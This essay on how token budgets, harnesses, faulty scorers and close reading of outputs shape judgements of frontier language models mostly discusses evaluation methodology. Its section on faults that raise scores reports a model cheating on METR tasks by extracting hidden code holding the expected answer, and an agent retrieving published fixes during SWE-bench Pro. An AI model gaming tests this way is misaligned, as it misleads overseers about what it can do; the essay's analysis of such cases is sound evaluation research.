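In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied budgets across several fields. They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026. Besides FrontierMath, they used command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench), changes to existing software (SWE-bench Pro), medical conversations (HealthBench) and expert questions from many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam). Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those attempts the harness reported whether each submitted answer was right. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and compaction let it continue when the conversation outgrew its context window.

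They then estimated the budget that published tests usually allow and measured how much scores rose when models were given more. If the usual budgets covered a range, they measured the rise from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
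| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

AISI's own summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports larger gains. It says that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks and by about 22 per cent on mathematics and academic tasks, although the budget for Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million. For software, the two accounts differ mainly in their starting budgets. One million tokens is near the bottom of the usual range, so a tester who stops there misses a lot of the improvement, while one who already allows 7 or 16 million misses very little.

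The FrontierMath gain was measured on only 12 problems, and McFadyen and colleagues report it as 11.7 ± 11.0 points. Their scoring was also generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any submission was right, even if the model had no feedback and later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. In this respect the measure resembles pass@k. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks.

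Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The larger gain is realistic for a programmer who can run the code or an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but not for someone asking a question that nobody has answered, who would have no such feedback.

### Why a cap stops the longest tasks first

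Longer tasks need more steps, so a fixed budget runs out on them first. AISI checked this on 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, though with a lot of variation.

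One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would stop an agent at the point the expert would reach after an hour and forty minutes. A ten-minute task would need only 250,000 tokens, so the cap would not affect it.

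A low token cap lowers a model's measured time horizon, the length of task (in human time) that it completes with a given probability. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models' horizon at 80 per cent probability rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A small cap also hid some of the progress between models, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Over the past year's models, the upward trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget.

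AISI's rule of thumb for choosing a budget is less convincing. Under this rule, an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. But at the rate from The Last Ones, a 40-hour week would need only 60 million tokens. Token use varies so much between tasks that a tester should check whether scores are still rising at the cap rather than rely on such a conversion.

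### What the last successes cost

AISI had first reported the pattern in March 2026, in work with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular let its agents take up to 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens *T*:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *T*.

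Each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, *b*. AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. The second budget is 25 times the first, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, reaching 50 per cent would take about 650 million tokens. The pattern can't continue past 100 per cent, but within the tested range a small increase in budget adds little to the success rate, even if a very large one would add a lot. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens.

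A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs averaged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on most hard ones, and a few approached $100. The expense comes from repeating runs, since five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 for one model at $10 a run.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a small budget, this cost is high because hardly any attempt succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants tasks done cheaply, but it may be too low for finding out whether a model can carry out a dangerous attack even once.

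AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's. It also says METR's results suggest that software tasks may not follow the same pattern.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how few actions a model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for six settings of reasoning effort. The table shows four of these settings, with rounded costs.

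| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacted the conversation when it became long.

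In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this matters, using the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol kept its past moves and some brief notes but lost the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and adding compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point to the same conclusion.

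The additions gave Astra memory, but it still had to discover the games' rules and plan its moves. Its score of 99.9 per cent is therefore good evidence of what it can do, and 62.7 per cent was not the limit of its ability. But memory alone doesn't win these games, since similar help left Sol at 38.3 per cent. (Sol's figures come from the public games and Astra's from a restricted set, so the gains are not strictly comparable.) The difference in scores between the harnesses depends on the model as well as the harness. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the Standard harness removed that reasoning.

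The bottom row of the table complicates this explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, there should have been little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handled the conversation itself. ARC Prize did not test the two additions separately.

ARC Prize now reports both results, but defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare developers and believes a future general intelligence should be able to succeed in it. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a human player remembers what they were thinking a move ago. Comparing Astra with Sol requires the same harness for both models. Many news reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8, but The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that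 Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and acknowledged making the same mistake in its own earlier coverage. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is still a large improvement on Sol's 7.8.

The makers of Strands Agents, another harness, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with it, compared with 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and deserves little weight until someone else reproduces the result.

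### Correct work that the scorer rejects

In SWE-bench, a programming test, each task comes from a real bug report in a public software project. The model gets the report and the code and has to write a fix. The scorer runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI had engineers pick 500 tasks that seemed fair, and published them in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults remained in the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests enforced details that the task did not require. One task asks for a program to read type labels in code, but its tests import a function called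 "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a function for finding roots, but the tests also cover two other faults.

The 59.4 per cent figure covers only tasks that o3 had trouble with, where faults are likely to be more common. Those faulty tasks number 82, or 16.4 per cent of the full 500. A model that solved every sound task and failed all 82 would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so better programming could have closed only a small part of the remaining 19-point gap.

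OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while engineers in a separate review put the figure at 34.1 per cent. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other tasks.

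FrontierMath had a similar problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. An error in a problem or its stored answer usually lowers scores, because a model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. The old version was therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

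Software faults, like bad answer keys, can make a model look less capable than it is. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, describes having to repair the test software it used for SWE-bench Pro after its first large runs.

### Faults that raise a score

Some faults make a model look better than it is. In SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found tests that checked too little of the requested change, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the review by AI agents.

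Suppose a model truly solves a share *p* of the tasks, while the scorer rejects a share *r* of correct solutions and accepts a share *f* of incorrect ones. Then

score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose a scorer rejects 20 per cent of correct answers (*r* = 0.2) and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones (*f* = 0.1). A strong model that solves 90 per cent of the tasks then scores 73 per cent, which is 17 points too low, and a weak model that solves 20 per cent scores 24 per cent, which is 4 points too high. As models improve, more of the scoring error comes from rejecting correct answers.

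Models may also have seen the answers. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash remembered SWE-bench Verified, and all three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some tasks. Such memory can help a model pass a faulty test. One task required a setting called "edit_only" that the description never clearly asked for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. Success on such a task depends partly on memory, and an equally good programmer without that memory would fail.

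An agent may also look up the answer during a test, which doesn't show that it couldn't have worked the answer out. According to a software company's blog (Hyrax, 2026), Cursor, which makes programming tools, found that 63 per cent of the successful SWE-bench Pro solutions by one version of Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Solutions with a retrieved fix had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14. If all the lost points came from those tasks, the model could solve about three-quarters of them without retrieving the fix, though memories from training may have helped.

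The way testers score cheating can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at a success rate of 50 per cent. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating runs gave about 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because the exclusion left several of the most informative long tasks without data.

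METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The first probably understates capability, since the model might have completed some of the tasks without cheating, and the last credits the model with work it didn't do. Rerunning the test with the loophole closed would be more informative than rescoring the old run.

### When a better harness changes little

In February 2026, METR (2026) tested whether a good enough harness can raise almost any low score. It used Claude Code and Codex, the programming harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI develop for their own models. METR normally uses two simpler harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct lets the model act, see the result and repeat. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the best one.

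METR compared the ReAct and Claude Code harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5, and the Triframe and Codex harnesses for GPT-5. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result.

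METR also looked for technical faults in the runs where the commercial harnesses had done badly, and found that the scorer had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those runs before making the comparison, which kept the scoring fault from looking like a weakness of the harnesses.

The commercial harnesses had some disadvantages. Their makers designed them for work with a person who checks in, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR thinks extra instructions not to give up early might help moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than the version trained for Codex, though it doubts that version would have more than doubled the time horizon. METR found no sign of a gain like Astra's, but the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

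The two results are compatible. On ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness removed a model's record of its own thinking, which it needed to learn a game over hundreds of moves. METR's simple harnesses already let the models use their tools repeatedly, with budgets of 8 or 16 million tokens, and more elaborate planning added little. McFadyen and colleagues found much the same with budgets on software tasks, where nearly doubling an already large limit on SWE-bench Pro raised the score by 0.3 points.

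## How reading many outputs shapes a researcher's judgement

Researchers also judge models by reading their outputs. Reading can reveal things that can't be seen from a score, such as a correct answer that the scorer rejected. But readers choose which outputs to look at, remember some better than others, and compare them with those of whatever model they used before. Two people who read the outputs of GPT-2 and GPT-3 closely formed opposite expectations of larger models.

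### Two close readers

By 2020, Gwern had generated a lot of poetry with GPT-2, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-3, and judged quality by how many samples it took to find one worth showing to other people. The share of outputs that a reader keeps is called the curation ratio. With the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), Gwern typically read a few hundred poems to find a good one. The number fell to between 50 and 100 with the largest (1.5 billion), and to about five, perhaps even three, with GPT-3 and a well-adjusted prompt. After a week of experiments, Gwern was impressed, especially by GPT-3's parodies of literary styles, which GPT-2 had not managed. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern urged people to read the samples, because readers could not have expected such writing from GPT-3's scores on standard language tests.

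nostalgebraist had read far more. By 2021, a bot that nostalgebraist ran on the social network Tumblr had written 80,138 posts, and for a long time nostalgebraist read every new one. The bot's model grew in three steps from 774 million parameters to 6.1 billion. Each step was almost imperceptible, although together they made the bot seem a little smarter. nostalgebraist could not name a single thing it had learned to do along the way. The larger models just wrote for longer before they stopped making sense.

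Some of GPT-3's outputs were very strange. One began as a nearly word-for-word copy of Wikipedia's article on the sixth Harry Potter film, then started making up the plot. Dumbledore died and was later found in the hospital wing, and the text ended with a cheerful review and the word "Advertisements". nostalgebraist thought that nobody would have written this, even as a joke, and expected GPT-4 to fail in the same way a little less often. The changes of genre may be less alien than they seem, since a web page can easily contain an article, a review and a label for advertising, but the contradiction about Dumbledore is harder to explain this way.

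Gwern and nostalgebraist were partly judging different increases in model size. Gwern compared GPT-2 with a model 116 times larger, while the bot's model grew only eightfold. But nostalgebraist had also used GPT-3 and still saw no new level of reasoning. They also published opposite extremes. Gwern's page collects outputs good enough to keep, while nostalgebraist admits to digging through plenty of unobjectionable text to find the Harry Potter sample. Neither selection fairly represents GPT-3's ordinary output.

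### What a curation ratio leaves out

Gwern suggested that going from 1 good sample in 100 to 1 in 5 might mean that GPT-3 was 20 times better. The size of that factor depends on how demanding the reader is. Suppose the quality of each model's outputs follows a bell curve, with the same spread for both models. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5 then means that average quality has risen by about 1.5 standard deviations. The same rise looks very different to readers with other standards:

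| Reader's standard | Kept from the older model | Kept from the newer model | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 1 in 2 | 93 in 100 | 1.9 times |
| Gwern's | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 20 times |
| Very strict | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 79 | 127 times |

The ratio helps someone who wants good poems estimate how many to read. It is a weaker measure of progress because Gwern knew which model had written each poem and may have judged the two models by different standards. Gwern had also fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry but could only adjust the prompt for GPT-3.

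nostalgebraist's objection was that the ratio doesn't show why the rejected outputs were bad. The essay imagines a student who gets half the questions wrong on a mathematics test and gives five possible reasons. They are in the first column below, and the other two columns show what each would imply.

| Why half the answers are wrong | If the student repeats the test | What would raise the score |
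|---|---|---|
| Knows only half the techniques | The same questions go wrong | Learning the other techniques |
| Gets tired or distracted | The later questions go wrong again | A shorter test |
| Has random lapses | Different questions go wrong | Several attempts per question |
| Is thrown by certain wordings | The same questions go wrong until someone rewords them | Rewording |
| Is acting the part of a weaker student | One slip leads to more of the same | A fresh start for each question |

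Only a student who hasn't learned the techniques lacks the ability to do the test. Given ten tries at each question, as in pass@k, this student still solves only half of them, while a student with random lapses solves nearly all.

According to nostalgebraist, people mostly fail through ignorance or tiredness, so we can infer what they understand from their scores. But language models constantly fail through random lapses, sensitivity to wording and role-playing. nostalgebraist expected this to remain true even when nearly every output was good enough to keep.

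This is a sound objection to treating a curation ratio as a measure of understanding. But a student who has random lapses, or who is acting a part, can do the whole test. If most of GPT-3's failures were like that, its curation ratio understated what it could do. nostalgebraist drew nearly the opposite lesson, finding it hard to credit any language model with any definite capability. That makes sense if a capability must be something one can rely on, like a colleague's knowledge of certain facts, but not if it is what a model can do under stated conditions. Much of the disagreement with Gwern comes from this difference in definition.

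### How rare errors take over the picture

nostalgebraist explains the effect of heavy reading through errors that a model makes perhaps once in 200 samples. New readers don't notice that the model is avoiding such an error, just as they wouldn't notice a colleague remembering that water flows downhill. It is part of the floor they think they are standing on. The first time the error appears, it looks like a crack in the floor. By the fortieth time they expect it. Once this has happened with enough different errors, they no longer picture a floor at all, only a chaos that sometimes takes the shape of one.

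If samples are independent and an error appears in a share *p* of them, the chance that a reader of *n* samples never sees it is

P(never seen) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an error appears in 1 of every 200 samples, someone who reads 20 samples has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90). A reader needs about 600 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Someone who reads 10,000 samples will see it about 50 times, and someone who read all 80,138 of the bot's posts would have seen it about 400 times.

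Language models make many kinds of rare error. Suppose there are 100 kinds, each appearing independently in one sample out of 200. Someone who reads 20 samples will see nine or ten of the kinds, mostly once each, and can easily dismiss each one as bad luck. Someone who reads 10,000 will see every kind about 50 times, even though about 61 per cent of the samples contain no errors of these kinds in either case. Reading more samples gives a better estimate of how often each error happens, but it also produces a longer list of errors, which a researcher can easily mistake for a high error rate.

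Both readers may also miss an improvement. Suppose a new model makes one of these errors once in 2,000 samples, a tenth as often as the old one. A person who reads 20 samples from each model will probably not see the error in either. Someone who reads 10,000 will still see the new model make it about five times, and will recognise it as something language models have always done. Neither will notice the improvement without counting the errors.

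### What other readers replied

janus, whose experiments with prompts nostalgebraist had praised, agreed with much of the essay in a long comment on *larger language models may disappoint you*. janus had asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28 per cent of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English and 50 per cent of the time after ten solved examples. When the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python, with no examples, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time. janus thought this supported nostalgebraist's picture of loosely connected subsystems, but also that the model had clearly learned to sort such lists and often failed to use what it had learned.

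nostalgebraist replied that such unreliability pointed to something shallower than a sorting method. GPT-3 was probably blending compressed memories of many programming tutorials that contained short lists. Longer lists might have helped to settle the question, since few tutorials print 50 numbers before and after sorting.

janus's main objection was that a gradual fall in the error rate can make new tasks possible quite suddenly, because errors compound over many steps, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If any bad token ruins a 100-token task, a model that picks acceptable tokens 90 per cent of the time almost never succeeds, while one at 99.9 per cent usually does. nostalgebraist hadn't thought of this argument and accepted that every task with many steps must have a range in which it applies. Ordinary writing improves more smoothly, nostalgebraist suggested, because an odd choice of word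 seldom ruins a text outright.

The objection is strong because it starts from nostalgebraist's own observation. If larger models go longer between mistakes, they can finish longer tasks, including some that earlier models almost never completed.

Another commenter doubted that GPT-3's failures were so different from human ones, saying the Harry Potter text resembled something a person might dream, or say during a stroke or a migraine. The commenter suggested that human minds may also be chaotic and just settle into sensible patterns far more often. That is speculation, but people who talk nonsense in their sleep can reason well the next morning, so a bizarre failure is weak evidence about what a system can do the rest of the time.

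### The 2021 forecast and what happened

nostalgebraist expected the larger language models of the future to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language tasks that one could imagine giving to GPT-3. They would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, or really in any way that even GPT-2 was not. It would become easier to get text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but little would come of it.

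The forecast has held up well for routine tasks but not for reasoning. The Olympiad gold medals, the completed 20-hour cyberattack and GPT-6 Astra's results on games without instructions all came within five years of it. Models have achieved a great deal, whether or not this counts as being smart in a new way.

A defender of the forecast could say that it was about size. Developers also trained these later systems to reason at length and gave many of them tools, so their results don't show what size alone would have achieved. nostalgebraist had also argued that larger models mainly make existing strengths more reliable. Yue and colleagues reported a related finding, that base models can already solve many of the problems that reinforcement learning seems to teach them to solve. But greater reliability lets people give a model work that they couldn't give it before.

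nostalgebraist's reply to janus helps to explain what went wrong. It describes careful thought as a game between a "babbler", which produces a stream of plausible words, and a "critic", which stops to check the result and usually rejects it. GPT-3 seemed to have only the babbler. By the time it could have noticed that it was making a bad argument, the argument was already part of the text it had to continue. nostalgebraist doubted that models of this type would develop the whole procedure internally. Reasoning models now do something close to it in writing. They produce an attempt, find a fault in it and try again, all within one output. Close reading had correctly identified something that GPT-3 lacked, but it could not show that later language models would lack it too.

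nostalgebraist was also right that models fail for reasons that would be odd in a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5's twenty recommendations to walk to the car wash are a recent example. The claim that abilities nearly always grow gradually with size did less well. In November 2021, nostalgebraist added a note about early results from BIG-Bench, whose organisers had shown two tasks that improved smoothly and two that improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

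A later forecast was easier to check. In *gpt-4 prediction*, posted before GPT-4's release in March 2023, nostalgebraist predicted that for at least a year businesses would use the model for roughly the same kinds and amount of work as GPT-3. nostalgebraist's main reason was that nobody yet knew what language models were good for. Training them to behave like an ideal assistant would only hide this problem, because the model would improvise its answer to every question about how to use it.

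nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI expected dramatic growth in its revenue, and that either the company's projection or the forecast would come true, but not both. Reuters had reported a projection of $1 billion for 2024. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, put annualised revenue for 2024 at $6 billion. That figure includes subscriptions from ordinary users of ChatGPT, so it is only indirect evidence of what businesses did, but by nostalgebraist's own test the forecast failed.

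In the same post, nostalgebraist was more careful about predicting particular skills. Models had learned to translate between many languages before they learned simple arithmetic, so there was no good basis for guessing which skill would come next. For that reason, nostalgebraist resisted predicting that GPT-4 wouldn't understand Morse code just because GPT-3 couldn't.

### Studying models by their behaviour

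Reading outputs can still be useful despite these failed forecasts. In *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that more people should do it seriously. He compared studying a model's internal computations to neuroscience and wanted a counterpart to psychology as well. Investigators would spend a lot of time with models and run small experiments on models of different sizes. They might check whether a model correctly continues "Grass is green, egg yolk is", or change a passage slightly to see whether the model's predictions depend on the meaning or on some superficial cue.

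Shlegeris thought this would help researchers who study models' internals, because they need to know which behaviours to explain. Shlegeris also thought it would help safety testers find inputs that lead a model to misbehave, but wouldn't have relied on it alone to prevent deception. Trott gives a more basic reason for such work in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*. Researchers can look up every number inside an openly available model, but those numbers don't explain what the model does.

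Measurement can also correct a reader's sense of what is easy. In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris and two colleagues had people guess the next token of internet text, the task that base models train on, and found that people seem to do much worse than the models. Someone who calls a base model's output senseless is judging it as writing, although the model was trained to predict the next token.

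It is hard to tell whether an experienced reader understands a model or just feels confident. William_S, a commenter on Shlegeris's post, suggested testing this with predictions. Before looking at the results, investigators could predict which BIG-Bench tasks a model would manage, or bet on which of two tasks would reach a certain score first. They could also predict what percentage of outputs from a prompt would have some property, then sample many outputs and count. Shlegeris liked the idea but was more interested in simpler questions, such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name from 100 tokens earlier than one from 50 tokens earlier.

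Predictions like these would have clarified the disagreement between Gwern and nostalgebraist. Suppose each had predicted what percentage of 200 GPT-3 stories would contain a flat contradiction. If Gwern had said 5 per cent and nostalgebraist 40, a count would have shown who knew the model better. If both had said 20 per cent, they would have agreed about GPT-3 and disagreed only about its successors, and reading more of GPT-3's stories would not have helped settle that.

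A program can make such predictions too. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (2025) describes asking a language model further questions after it answers, then using the probabilities of its responses to predict whether the first answer was right. A simple statistical model trained on those probabilities reliably predicted correctness on question-answering and reasoning tests, without access to the language model's internals.

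*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) distinguishes exploratory prompting, which looks for new behaviour, from formal studies, which vary prompts to test a hypothesis. In one of its examples, researchers who explored an early version of GPT-4 in 2023 reported that it could write stories with hidden messages and program a small 3D game. A later study compared closely related tasks and found surprising gaps. The model could decode a message in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet by a fixed number of places, but it had trouble encoding one. A researcher who had tried only decoding would probably have assumed that the model understood the cipher.

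Gwern and nostalgebraist were both exploring. Exploration can show that a model sometimes writes a good parody or sometimes loses track of who is dead. Researchers need a planned comparison to find out how often each happens and what affects it.

### Why the remaining flaws stand out

A software engineer who uses AI models every day suggested in 2026 that heavy users focus on the remaining flaws, overlook how much the models have improved, and so underestimate both current models and future improvements. The engineer compares these users to a writing teacher who says little about the weaker students but complains at length about the best one. This is one user's reflection, without measurements to support it. The engineer also mentions respected colleagues, all skilled users, who don't expect AI to replace human engineers within ten years. Their attention to flaws may be reasonable, since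 a rare but serious mistake can prevent a company from leaving a job to a model.

Expectations of GPT-3 had shifted in a similar way. Gwern recalled in 2022 that many people scoffed at the model when it came out and were amazed by its samples half a year later. After another year and a half, people were again disappointed by its results, this time because everyone took it for granted that a larger model would do better.

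nostalgebraist's notes for an unwritten part of the 2021 essay describe a bias in the other direction. People are amazed by the first language model they see and give the credit to its size, although a smaller model may already have had most of the traits that impressed them. That may explain the excitement of people who had never tried GPT-2, but Gwern had used it extensively.

Experiments suggest that people overreact to a model's errors. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan told participants whether a person or a language model had answered one question correctly, then asked whether the same person or model would get a related question right. They collected about 19,000 judgements. Participants were much worse at predicting models than at predicting people, and changed their minds about a model more after a wrong answer than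 after a right one.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a reason for some of these mistakes in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). People expect a model to struggle with the same tasks as humans, so when it fails one that is easy for humans, they conclude that it must be bad at much else. This inference is sensible when judging a person, but a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may still be good at mathematics. These studies examined people who had seen only a few answers, so they don't show whether reading thousands of outputs would correct the mistake or reinforce it.

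### Reading outputs systematically

The most important precaution when judging a model by reading its outputs is to pick them at random before looking at any, because the outputs people post online or remember are rarely typical. If Gwern and nostalgebraist had both published the first 50 outputs from an agreed set of prompts, other people could have judged GPT-3's ordinary writing for themselves.

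Readers also need several samples per prompt, since a single one may be lucky or unlucky. William_S made this point about OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, which showed only one output at a time. But extra samples from one prompt are a poor substitute for more prompts. If a reader takes *m* samples from each prompt, and results from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then *n* samples give about as much information about the overall error rate as

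*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent samples. With 20 samples from each of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 outputs are worth only about 19.

It also helps to define the types of error in advance and count how many outputs contain each. Useful categories for mathematics problems might include misreading the question, choosing a wrong method, making a slip in the working, and giving a correct answer that the scorer rejects. Each needs a different remedy. A second reader should independently classify some of the same outputs. If the two readers often disagree, the categories are probably too vague.

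When comparing models, readers should not know which model wrote which output. Someone else can remove the names and shuffle the order. If a reader picks the better output in each of 50 pairs and the models don't really differ, the reader will favour one model or the other at least 33 times in only about 3 per cent of such tests. nostalgebraist found the difference between the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models so slight that it might have been confirmation bias. An afternoon of blind comparisons could have tested that.

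Agents now produce far more text than anyone can read. Tools for searching it include Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which works with transcripts from AISI's testing software, Inspect. A researcher describes a behaviour in ordinary words, and a language model searches the transcripts for it. This makes it practical to look for an error that appears once in 200 runs, but the search also makes mistakes.

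Suppose 50 of 10,000 transcripts contain a certain error. If a search for it finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag 45 real cases and about 100 false ones. Reporting the number of flags would make the error seem nearly three times as common as it is. Reading all 145 flagged transcripts removes the false alarms but doesn't reveal the five cases the search missed. A random sample of 100 unflagged transcripts would contain none of those five about 95 per cent of the time. A more efficient check is to run the search on transcripts in which people have already found the error and count how many it catches.

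## Testing capability by fine-tuning and internal measurements

A model's outputs show only how it responded to the prompts it was given. Researchers can make the task much clearer by training the model further, and they can inspect the numbers inside the model for knowledge that it never puts into words. Both methods find capabilities that prompting misses, but both can also lead researchers to credit a model with capabilities it doesn't have.

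### Food at the end of the maze

nostalgebraist argued that testing a base model with prompts is like testing a mouse in a maze with no food at the end, because the model was trained to predict text and a wrong answer may be a good prediction. nostalgebraist proposed "ecological evaluation" instead, which means training the model on the task itself, or rewarding it for succeeding, so that it no longer has to infer what the tester wants.

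The usual way to test capability is supervised fine-tuning. The tester collects questions with correct answers, adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable, and then asks the model new questions. The tester can also leave the parameters unchanged and train only a small extra layer that turns the model's internal activations into an answer. A third way is to build the model into a program that plays a text-based game for reward, and see whether the program learns to use the model.

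nostalgebraist found it odd that the researchers who did this mostly worked with small models, while those who wanted to know what huge models could do mostly relied on prompts. The paper that introduced GPT-3 shows why this mattered. OpenAI gave GPT-3 prompts that typically contained 10 to 100 solved examples, and compared it with a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older Google model about 500 times smaller. On most tasks the two did about equally well. nostalgebraist saw two possibilities. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts had shown, or making a model 500 times larger had added hardly any intelligence. The essay said that nobody knew which, and that no amount of prompting would settle it.

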